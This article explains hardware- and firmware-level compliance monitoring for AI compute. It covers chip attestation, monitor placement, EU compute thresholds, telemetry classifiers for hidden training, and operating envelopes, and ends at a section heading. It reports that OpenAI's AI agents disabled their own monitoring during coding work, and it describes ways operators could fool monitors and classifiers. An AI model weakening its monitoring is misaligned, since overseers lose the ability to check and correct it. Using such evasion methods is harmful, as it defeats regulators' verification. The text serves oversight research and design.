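# Compliance monitoring built into AI hardware and firmware: logging, drift detection and enforcement of operating limits

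## What is compliance monitoring built into an AI system?

Compliance monitoring built into an AI system is a layer of hardware or low-level software that checks whether the system is running within approved limits. The system may be a data-centre cluster that trains large language models, or a machine in which AI controls some function, such as a car or medical equipment. The monitor measures what the system is doing, compares the measurement with the operating envelope (the approved set of conditions, configurations and behaviours), and records the result in a protected log. If it finds a breach, it reports the breach to someone outside the system or responds itself, for instance by slowing the machine down.

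For AI chips, the complete arrangement is still a proposal, although manufacturers already ship several of its parts. The proposals mostly concern accelerators, processors built for AI computation that are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Accelerators are mainly used for training, which adjusts a model's weights (its internal numbers) using a large body of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Training the largest models takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results over fast links, so the traffic between chips is one of the more informative things to measure.

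*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to keep traffic between chips below 1 gigabyte per second outside an authorised group, or pod. The proposal grew out of a request for comment by the US export-control agency. Suppose the operator, who owns or runs the cluster, has accepted that limit as part of the envelope, and a meter on one accelerator counts 90 gigabytes leaving the pod in a minute. The monitor calculates a rate of 1.5 gigabytes per second, 50% above the limit, and logs the chip's identity, the time, the reading and the limit. It then either sends the log entry to the verifier (the regulator, auditor or treaty partner that relies on the monitor) or throttles the link.

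Each step can fail independently. The meter may miss traffic that takes another route. The limit may be so poorly chosen that copying a backup trips it. Someone may delete the log entry. The verifier may receive a message that did not come from that chip, though computer security has well-developed tools for this last problem.

### Trusting a reading from a distance

Two of those tools, hashes and digital signatures, are mathematical. A hash is a short string of fixed length computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. To create a digital signature, the device signs a message with a private key that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this device signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

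*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip would sign its readings for a verifier. The chip first generates its key pair, ideally in a security module, a small component that does little except hold keys and perform cryptography. The verifier gets the public key before any measuring starts. The chip then collects its readings, signs them and sends them to the verifier, who checks the signature. A false reading can still carry a valid signature, however. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a security module can work perfectly and still give an untrustworthy result if the data going into it is corrupt.

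The verifier also needs to know what software handled the reading before it was signed. Much of that software is firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls a device's hardware beneath the operating system. With secure boot, the hardware checks the signature on each piece of firmware at start-up and blocks anything unsigned. These checks have to start from a root of trust, a small hardware component that holds secret keys and that nothing else checks. In Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, the root of trust relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip.

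*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, describes how the H100's generation, Hopper, starts up. A small controller, the Foundation Security Processor, boots first. The driver on the host computer then sends it more firmware, and the processor checks the signatures before launching the firmware that manages the rest of the GPU. The study infers that a different engine on the chip produces the signed report for outsiders, whereas a 2023 talk at Nvidia's conference assigned that job to the Foundation Security Processor. The discrepancy is small, but it concerns which component a verifier would have to trust.

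That signed report is an attestation, a statement by a device about its identity and the software loaded on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a remote party can trace back to the manufacturer's root of trust. "Measurement" here means a hash of the software, not a reading of power or traffic. A verifier can therefore use attestation to check which monitoring program started, but not whether the program later counted correctly or whether the operating envelope was sensible.

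To keep the program intact after launch, designers use a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. According to the same benchmark study, current Nvidia systems extend this protected area across the main processor and the GPU, and encrypt the link between them as well as any links between GPUs. Ansari, writing in April 2026, still treated the lack of multi-GPU support as the central obstacle to attesting large training runs. The newer hardware removes part of that obstacle, at least for GPUs within one system, but a frontier training run spans many systems.

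Chip firms built these isolation features to sell cloud computing, where a customer can process private data on a provider's machine without the provider seeing it. A compliance monitor would rely on the same isolation for protection from the machine's operator, who may have physical access to the hardware and plenty of time to tamper with it.

### Where the monitor can sit

A monitor can occupy at least five positions in or around a server, which differ in what the monitor can measure and who can interfere with it.

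| Position | What a monitor there can measure | Who can alter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the accelerator's die | Arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic on the chip's links, power | The chip's designer and manufacturer; an owner with laboratory equipment |
| In the accelerator's firmware | Whatever the chip's counters and sensors expose | Whoever holds the signing key; anyone who can exploit a flaw in the firmware |
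| In the board's management controller | Temperature, voltage, fan speed, power, hardware faults | The operator's administrators; an intruder with their credentials |
| In a software agent on the host | Utilisation, and the layout of the whole cluster | Anyone, or any program, with administrator rights |
| In a separate device | Power draw and network traffic outside the chip | Whoever owns the device or can reach its sensors |

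Counters on the die are closest to the computation. The H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic, but engineers added these counters for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. A compliance monitor needs what they call a secure meter, which the user cannot control and which resets only when permitted.

Ansari compares three ways to add compliance monitoring to an AI chip. Adapting the existing counters is the cheapest, but Ansari judges it the weakest against an adversary because firmware interfaces give access to the counters. The second design spreads small security blocks across the chip. On an H100, 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of the die, but they would be exposed, with no single protective boundary around them. The third design puts one extra processor beside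 the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it can inspect every instruction and all data passing in or out. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, call this a guarantee processor and want it to support verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and Ansari found no published work on how much this design would slow the chip.

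Monitoring on the chip itself also requires trusting the supplier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that on-chip features give more transparency into what a chip is doing than monitoring placed anywhere else, but it also lists severe security problems, including suppliers whom the verifier has no reason to trust. If a country designs its own accelerators, its treaty partners are relying on a root of trust made by the country they are monitoring.

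Firmware can read only what the hardware exposes, but a manufacturer can add a firmware monitor to chips it has already sold. A change to the silicon reaches only new chips, after years of design and production. However, whoever holds the key used to sign firmware updates can replace the monitor with a valid update. An operator who knows of a flaw in an old version may also prefer to keep it. To prevent this, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module that stops the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date.

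The management controller is a small separate computer on a server's main board that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and, according to the US National Security Agency (2023), keeps its capabilities even when the server is shut down. The trade publication SecurityWeek lists temperature, voltage, humidity and fan speed among its usual readings. For the DGX B300, a current Nvidia server, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* also lists event logs, the GPU power limit and power capping, so the controller can already take some action as well as measure. However, none of these readings measures how much arithmetic the server performs, and the controller belongs to the operator. It can also undermine monitors elsewhere in the machine, as the agency warns that an intruder in the controller can switch off secure boot.

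Further up the stack, the operator can run a monitoring agent as ordinary software on the host. This monitor is the easiest to install and remove, but it can cover more of the system than one on a chip. O'Gara and colleagues observe that cluster-management software can already give operators a detailed picture of a cluster's structure, while a network card or switch has information only about the devices directly connected to it. A rule about the size of a training cluster is hard to check from inside one chip, however secure the chip is. Moving the monitor closer to the silicon makes it harder to alter but limits the information it can collect, so a designer who wants both breadth and security has to combine readings from many chips.

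A separate device is "built-in" only in a loose sense, but it is included here because it can check the monitoring at the other positions. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the eight include on-chip verification, and all four also include off-chip verification, such as measuring a facility's power and network traffic. Off-chip instruments might also cover accelerators that lack adequate security features, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether these instruments could cover every case.

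### Cooperative and adversarial operators

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the operator wants. A cooperative operator wants to find faults. If the meter shows 1.5 gigabytes per second against a limit of 1, they look for a misconfigured job or a cable in the wrong port. With such an operator, the monitor's errors are accidental, and better sensors or more data will reduce them. Resettable counters and host software may be adequate in this case.

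An adversarial operator can hide the breach in several ways. The simplest is to reset the counter. A subtler way is to route data to other chips through the host processor, so that the meter on the direct link doesn't register it. O'Gara and colleagues expect this detour to slow training somewhat, and suggest that designers could add delay to that route to slow it further. The operator might also disguise the job by mixing in irrelevant computation, or split it across several data centres so that no single log shows the whole job. Someone who copies a chip's private key can have a different machine sign any readings they choose.

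CNAS distinguishes three levels of hostility. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out. These differences affect what engineers have to build. A tamper-evident chip, which retains visible traces of interference, deters someone who fears being caught, provided that inspectors check it. It does not deter an operator who is indifferent to discovery, so the hardware itself must withstand that operator's attack. CNAS says that designers of commercial security features do not typically have in mind a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

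Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard even between states, by analogy with nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating detectable. This seems reasonable for a treaty whose members would suffer if they were caught cheating. Tamper evidence is much less reassuring for smuggled chips, because their new owners have already broken the rules and don't expect an inspection.

The same distinction applies to test results. Ansari cites classifiers that were 95% accurate at inferring from power and network readings whether a cluster was training AI, but nobody was trying to disguise the workloads. The result is good evidence about cooperative operators and very little evidence about operators who would hide what they run. An operator can also be cooperative about some things and not others. A company may want to know when its chips are failing but not want a regulator to know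 how long it trained a model.

### Where the idea came from

The idea took its present form in January 2024, in two American reports about export controls. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* on 8 January in response to the smuggling of AI chips and the drawbacks of controls broad enough to prevent it. The report proposed building two functions into the chip itself. Verification would let users make claims about their computing that others can check, and operating licences would let a manufacturer or regulator decide periodically whether to renew permission to use the chip. On 18 January the research organisation RAND released *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, on technical solutions that would exempt certain chips from the controls. It examined a "fixed set", in which chips communicate at full speed only within an authorised pod, and offline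 licensing, in which a chip loses most of its performance when its licence runs out.

In its report, CNAS stressed that much of the necessary technology already existed. Phones use on-chip features to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. But CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to complete the remaining work, mostly on resistance to tampering. Two years later, Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and still placed on-chip metering of computation among those that need research and development.

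O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a workshop held in August 2024, broadened the aim from export control to the oversight of AI development and sorted the mechanisms into four classes:

- Verifiable training and inference covers signed reports of how much computing a job used and what kind of job it was, and more ambitiously of what data went into a model or which safety tests its developer ran.
- Verifiable cluster configuration concerns how many accelerators are joined by fast links.
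- Location verification estimates where a chip is from the time it takes to return a signed answer to a challenge from servers in known places.
- Offline licensing makes a chip's performance depend on a cryptographic key that expires after a set amount of work.

The classes differ in how much they use each of the four monitoring steps. Location verification consists almost entirely of measurement and reporting. A licence includes its own small envelope, which is the amount of work the chip is permitted to do, and an automatic consequence when the chip reaches that limit.

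These proposals are less independent than their number suggests, because they come from a small group of specialists who read each other's work and write together. Kulp led the RAND report and co-authored O'Gara's. James Petrie, another of O'Gara's co-authors, also works on the guarantee processor and designed the scattered security blocks.

CNAS and RAND had worried about the chip's owner, but Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, was worried about the model itself, which he called devious. He told a conference in Santa Clara in September 2025 that safety "has to be built into the hardware", because safety work in software assumes that the hardware is secure and that someone can always pull the plug. As reported in The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, he called for telemetry in the silicon (measurements that the device reports about itself) to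 detect abnormal patterns of computing and memory use, real-time kill switches in the systems that coordinate AI clusters, and constant hardware monitoring for more than debugging.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring during routine coding work (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, 2026). The incident is a concrete reason to put at least part of a monitor below any software that an AI can reach. But telemetry from a chip measures multiplications, memory traffic and power, so it has a better chance of exposing an unapproved training run than of exposing an agent that does something harmful during ordinary inference.

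## What can a chip or device measure about the AI running on it?

A chip can measure how hard it is working, how much data it moves and which software it has loaded. A device that contains a whole AI system, such as a car or a hospital scanner, can also record the model's inputs and outputs. These signals fall into four groups, which help answer different compliance questions.

| Kind of signal | Examples | Compliance question it can help to answer |
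| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical signals | Power draw, temperature, clock speed | Is the chip busy, and is it within its power and speed limits? |
| Activity counters | Arithmetic operations, memory traffic, traffic between chips | How much computation ran, and what kind was it? |
| Configuration | Hashes of the firmware and of the model's weights | Are these the approved software and the approved model? |
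| Model-level signals | Statistics of the inputs, the model's confidence, its outputs | Is the model working on the kind of data its approval covers, and what is it producing? |

Physical signals are the easiest to collect because chips already need them to avoid overheating. They are enough to check a limit on power or clock speed, and a large training run shows up clearly on an electricity meter. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. But a climate simulation can also draw a lot of power for weeks, and as of April 2026 Ansari knew of no published figure for how often power monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing as AI training.

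Activity counters measure computation more directly. Proposals for monitoring AI training rely on them because most legal limits on training are stated as a number of operations.

A hash of a model's weights can show very reliably whether a device holds a particular version of the model, such as the version of a diagnostic model that a regulator has approved. After any further training the hash will no longer match, but the mismatch cannot show how much the model has changed or whether the change matters. The regulator also has to decide which files to hash, because a new system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) or a small set of add-on weights can change the model's behavior without changing the hash of the main weights file.

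Model-level signals require a monitor in the software that runs the model. An AI system that reads chest scans might log the average brightness of the images, the share in which it finds a tumour, and the probability it assigns to each finding. If the share with tumours doubles after the hospital replaces its scanner, something has gone wrong, and power readings would not show it. The model's confidence is of limited use because models can be confident and wrong, especially on data unlike their training data. Outputs are the most direct evidence of what an AI system does, but they are also the most sensitive data to log.

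### Estimating the computation in a training run

Compute accounting counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for decimal numbers. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is meant as a filter, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable metric for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny.

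The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a formula for estimating the total from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran, in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved.

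Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The European Commission takes the H100's peak rate to be 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes 50% utilisation in its own examples. The estimate is then:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.28 × 10²⁵

This run is 28% over the threshold. At 35% utilisation, the same chips would have done 0.90 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, putting the run under the threshold. Whether the run exceeds the threshold therefore depends on utilisation, the hardest of the four numbers to establish from outside. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in a developer's estimate, so a developer could properly report 1.28 × 10²⁵ for a run whose true total was between about 0.9 and 1.7 × 10²⁵.

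Nvidia's management software displays "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all. A chip can show 100% while achieving a small fraction of its peak rate, so this reading is not a valid value for U in the formula.

A counter of completed operations would remove the need to guess utilisation. It would also help with the peak rate, which depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the rates for the A100, the H100's predecessor: 19.5 trillion operations per second for 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores, and 312 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers on its specialised cores. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, so an auditor who assumes the wrong format could easily be out by a factor of two or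 more.

Energy is a poor substitute for a counter. Kimpson and colleagues model a chip's power draw like this:

P = r × F + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is all other power use, such as idle draw and cooling. r changes with the number format, the voltage, where the chip stores the numbers and even the values it multiplies, so an auditor can't find F just by subtracting the overhead and dividing by a fixed r. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements on an older generation of chips in which one arithmetic operation or on-chip memory access used between 0.03 and 100 picojoules. The same energy reading is therefore compatible with very different amounts of computation, whether the meter is inside or outside the chip.

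Even a perfect counter would not produce the legal figure. A counter records what the hardware executed, which can be more than the training method required. For example, training software often throws away intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. A counter includes this repeated work, which the Commission lets developers leave out.

The Commission's second method avoids this problem by starting from the model's design. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the model's weights) × the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens needs about 7.5 × 10²² operations.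 An auditor could compare this figure with a hardware count. A modest excess in the hardware count might come from recomputation, but a large one would need explaining.

Whether computation counts toward a legal total also depends on its purpose. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the computation behind all 100. It does not count safety evaluations, failed experiments, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose answers a smaller model learns to imitate. Generating training data and answering customers are the same inference job at the chip level, so someone has to attach a purpose to each job before the chip's counts can be turned into a legal total. At present, the developer does this. Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the US under its 2023 executive order had all relied on self-reported compute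 figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### Which chips worked together

In the example above, each H100 performed about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/7,000 of the systemic-risk threshold. Each chip's log would show the same total if the developer had trained 100 unrelated models on 100 chips each, though each model would then have used only about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, far below the threshold. Because the threshold applies to a model, a verifier who adds up per-chip totals must know which chips contributed to which model.

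O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about verifying claims of training compute, and suggest encrypting the links between components as one way to establish which are connected. According to Ansari, cloud providers already record chip-hours, accelerator types and network layout for commercial reasons, so a regulator could use those records now. But a provider's records cover only its own data centres, and a developer can use several providers or buy its own hardware.

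Even a complete map of the network links might not show which clusters' compute must be counted together. The Commission requires a developer that merges the weights of separately trained models to add up the compute of all of them, so two clusters on different continents can contribute to one legal total without exchanging any data until both have finished. One remedy would be to log a hash of the weights at the start and end of every job, so that an auditor could follow a model from one cluster to the next. This would add a configuration signal to the operation counts, but someone would still have to declare the merge.

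### Telling training from inference

Compute accounting assumes that someone knows which jobs were training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested whether a monitor could identify training runs from readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, even when the operator disguises the job. Earlier classifiers had done well only on workloads that nobody was trying to hide.

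Rahman and Tajdari read nine signals once a second: the utilisation of the chip and of its memory, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the job, and it gives no direct access to weights or training data. The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU, and took about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. In the other 185, the chip was idle or doing other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, rendering or scientific simulation. In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise what they were doing.

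Their software cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as averages, trends and rhythms. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each window. Each tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the forest combines the trees' votes. The version intended for deployment first separates AI from other work, then training from inference.

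The second stage ignores absolute levels of power and memory and uses only how they change over time, because a snapshot of how hard the chip is working can make inference look like training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

The pattern over time is more revealing because training is repetitive. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took readings with a separate probe on a GPU's power supply. They divide each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, in which the chip changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. They found that the update stands out most, as a quieter interval in which they expect memory speed to be the limiting factor.

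Across the whole corpus, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and had a false-positive rate of 3.06%, so it labelled about one in 33 windows of other work as training. Over a large fleet of chips, that rate would produce many false alarms. Shortening the window to five seconds barely reduced the accuracy. When the researchers withheld all data from one GPU model and then tested on it, accuracy stayed above 99% whichever model they left out, so a verifier might not need a new classifier for each new Nvidia chip. This result depended on varied training data, as classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

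The 98.2% figure comes from runs that were not in the classifier's training data, but that data included other runs with the same disguises. To test new disguises, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they devised ways to beat the current classifier and then retrained it. The table gives the share of disguised training that each version detected. The ranges cover the different disguises within a round.

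| Round | Trained only on undisguised work | Version from the previous round | Retrained, disguise already seen | Retrained, disguise not seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6–96% | – | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, attacker knows the classifier's internals | – | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

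The last column is a better guide to catching a real evader than the perfect scores on familiar disguises, because a real evader would not supply labelled examples. On average, the classifier detected 95.2% of training under a family of disguises it had not seen, or 92.2% if the average includes the fifth round (white-box attacks). (Gargiulo and Kulp later gave this average as 98.2%, which is the accuracy on the whole corpus.) But even here the classifier had learned from other disguises in the same round, some of them closely related. The "previous round" column is closer to what an inspector would face with a wholly new approach. Detection there was little better than a coin toss in round 3 and fell to 6% for one attack in round 5.

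Rahman and Tajdari describe round 5 as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. This may be more likely with a built-in monitor, because if the classifier ships inside the chip, every owner has a copy to attack, and its secrecy depends on the hardware protecting it.

The results for several GPUs matter most for frontier AI, since nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. In those tests, detection of unseen disguises was at least 99.6%, helped by the traffic that chips must exchange when they train together. However, the largest test used eight GPUs in one machine, whereas a frontier run uses thousands across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari plausibly expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication, but this hasn't been tested.

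Other gaps in the testing could make the classifier look better than it is. The disguises used standard AI software rather than custom low-level GPU code, and all the chips were Nvidia's. The corpus also lacked inference services that handle many users at once. These make up much of the legitimate work in an AI data centre, so the 3.06% false-positive rate might not hold there.

Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect the defender to win. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a token uses about three times as much energy as running inference on it. An evader can spread that energy use over time but cannot avoid it. They are right, but none of the nine signals measures the number of tokens processed, so high energy use could come from either training or a busy inference service. Hiding a training run by spreading out its energy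 use does lower throughput, and the delay might well deter a commercial developer in a race, but it might not deter a government that wants one secret model.

The experiment is most directly useful to cloud providers, who control the host machine and could watch for customers hiding training runs. An operator who owns the hardware could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that protected hardware would prevent this, and said that their results depend on this assumption.

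### What closer profiling costs

More detailed counters can support more specific checks. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks claims about a model's size while the model is running inference. A customer who pays for a large model might want to check that the provider has not substituted a smaller one, and a regulator might want to check that a model stays below a size limit. The system looks for a model that would violate the claim and still fit the observed counts. In the project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, the tests use claims set 25% above or below the actual size, and the supported GPUs include the H100.

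Measuring in this much detail slows the GPU's work considerably. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE reads 24 counters for each small program that runs on the GPU, identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, and adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A job that normally takes one minute would take between 13 and 54 minutes. WAVE's accuracy can't be compared with the 98.2% Rahman and Tajdari report for their own method, because WAVE was distinguishing between types of inference, but it does slow jobs more than their method does. With this much slowdown, a verifier could run only spot checks, and an operator whose jobs suddenly took 13 times as long would know that a check was under way.

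Most of WAVE's overhead comes from Nsight Compute, the profiler it uses to collect its counts, which Nvidia makes for programmers debugging their code. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a design that builds the counters and a validator into the GPU itself. The validator compares the counts with a stored reference for the expected program. Because the counting and checking happen alongside the computation, the design slows it very little, and the main overhead is moving the samples across the chip. But *ShadowScope* evaluates a proposed circuit, which a manufacturer would have to add to new chips. For hardware already in data centres, the practical choice is between coarse readings with little overhead and slower, more detailed profiling.

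### What content-blind signals cannot show

Measurements of power, operation counts and traffic between chips describe the computation but not the information in it, so they cannot show what a model is for. A GPU multiplies the same kinds of matrices whether a developer is adapting a model to design vaccines or toxins.

Training compute totals are also weak evidence of whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. It was a better proxy when the EU drafted its law. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data, then took 90–99% of training compute, and more compute consistently meant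 a more capable model. Developers now also gain a lot of capability from other methods, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The Commission's accounting rules leave out the larger model's training, so the smaller model can be very capable for its official compute total.

Figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published on 4 December 2026 support the same conclusion. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a shared speed limit based on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A monitor could in principle collect this measure during training. Kaplan replied that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities, as reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He attributed such gaps to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding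 at tasks. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at that number, so it would not have covered them.

The lower European threshold has the opposite problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

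A model's abilities also depend on how much computation its user uses for a task after training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even an accurate record of training compute would not reflect the effect of a larger token budget. A monitor that counted operations during inference might detect an unusually long job, but could not distinguish an attack from a long, legitimate programming task.

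Harmful outputs are even harder for a chip or device to detect, because the same model needs nearly the same arithmetic to produce a recipe as a threat of the same length.

### Access to content and its cost in privacy

A person or a program has to read an output to judge whether it was harmful, and someone has to run a model on test questions to judge what it is capable of. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the computer performing inference needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Extending any of that access to a verifier is difficult because the inputs may include medical records or private conversations, and the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless design could give governments a new means of surveillance.

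An automated reader could check conversations inside a trusted execution environment, next to the model, and release only its verdicts. The verifier could then learn that the reader had flagged three conversations without seeing any of the others. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sees promise in using such environments to monitor AI deployments while preserving users' privacy, but questions whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Even on secure hardware, the reader will make mistakes, and someone will have to look at the flagged conversations. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that protected hardware could also let auditors test a model's capabilities without direct access to its weights.

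Another approach is to record a cluster's traffic and check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to compute hashes of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which would go to a separate facility for a compliance check designed to preserve privacy. Most of the content would stay private, but the operator would have to store enormous amounts of data in case the auditor asked for it, and the check would come after any harm had been done.

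Measurements that avoid content can still reveal private information. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack that times the movement of data between a processor's memory and a GPU's. A classifier trained on one provider's machine identified which of 20 language models was running on another provider's machine 72% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. *Energon* (2025) uses power and temperature readings, which cloud customers can often see without special permissions, to infer details of a model's architecture. *TranScope* (2026) found that readings from a processor's activity counters differed measurably depending on whether the text fed into a model matched its training data, so they may also hint at what the model learned from.

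These attacks used their own tools, and some used much more detailed readings than nine numbers a second, so they do not show that Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry would leak as much. But they do show that telemetry can be more or less "privacy-preserving", the term Rahman and Tajdari use for theirs. A verifier who asks for more signals, or more frequent readings, can monitor the AI better but also learns more about the developer's trade secrets.

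Chip makers face a similar problem when they want performance data from their customers. *Penrose* (2025) describes a system that would collect counters from GPUs around the world and combine them in encrypted form, so that the manufacturer sees overall statistics but not any one user's activity. This solution can't be applied directly to compliance monitoring, which has to identify the particular operator who broke the rules. The device could instead classify its own readings and send only the conclusion, such as "training" or "not training". That would reveal much less, but the verifier would have no raw readings to check and would have to trust the classifier.

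## How is an approved operating envelope defined, and how is drift detected?

An operating envelope is a list of conditions that a monitor can test. Each condition specifies a variable the monitor can measure, the values that variable may take, the period over which to measure it, and the response if it goes outside those values. For example, a condition could limit traffic leaving the pod to an average of 1 gigabyte per second over any minute. A requirement that the operator use the chips responsibly couldn't be a condition, because no instrument measures responsibility.

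A condition can be written as (v, L, w, r). At each moment, the monitor summarizes the variable v over the last w seconds, for example by taking its average or maximum. If the summary falls outside the permitted values L, the monitor carries out the response r. The system is inside its envelope only while it meets every condition.

Suppose a regulator approves a cluster for inference but not for training. A short envelope for each accelerator might look like this:

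| Variable | Limit | Time window | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the firmware | On the approved list | At start-up, then hourly | Report at once |
| Traffic leaving the pod | 1 gigabyte per second on average | One minute | Log, and report if repeated |
| 30-second periods that look like training | At most 150 | One day | Ask the operator for job records |
| Time since the last signed reading | 10 minutes | Continuous | Treat as a breach |

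Without the last condition, an operator could comply by unplugging the monitor. A hospital device that looks for tumours in chest scans needs different variables:

| Variable | Limit | Time window | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the model's weights | The approved version | Every start-up | Refuse to run |
| Scanner model and settings | On the approved list | Every scan | Mark the result as outside approved use |
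| Brightness of the images | Close to that of the approval data | 1,000 scans | Notify the hospital |
| Share of findings that radiologists overturn | No lasting rise above 2% | Successive groups of 1,000 scans | Notify the manufacturer and regulator |

The time window over which a data rate is averaged can matter as much as the limit. A chip that sends 30 gigabytes in ten seconds and then nothing for 50 seconds averages 3 gigabytes per second over the first ten seconds but 0.5 over the full minute. If the limit is between those two rates, the chip exceeds it when measured over the ten seconds but complies when measured over the minute.

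### Written envelopes for cars and medical devices

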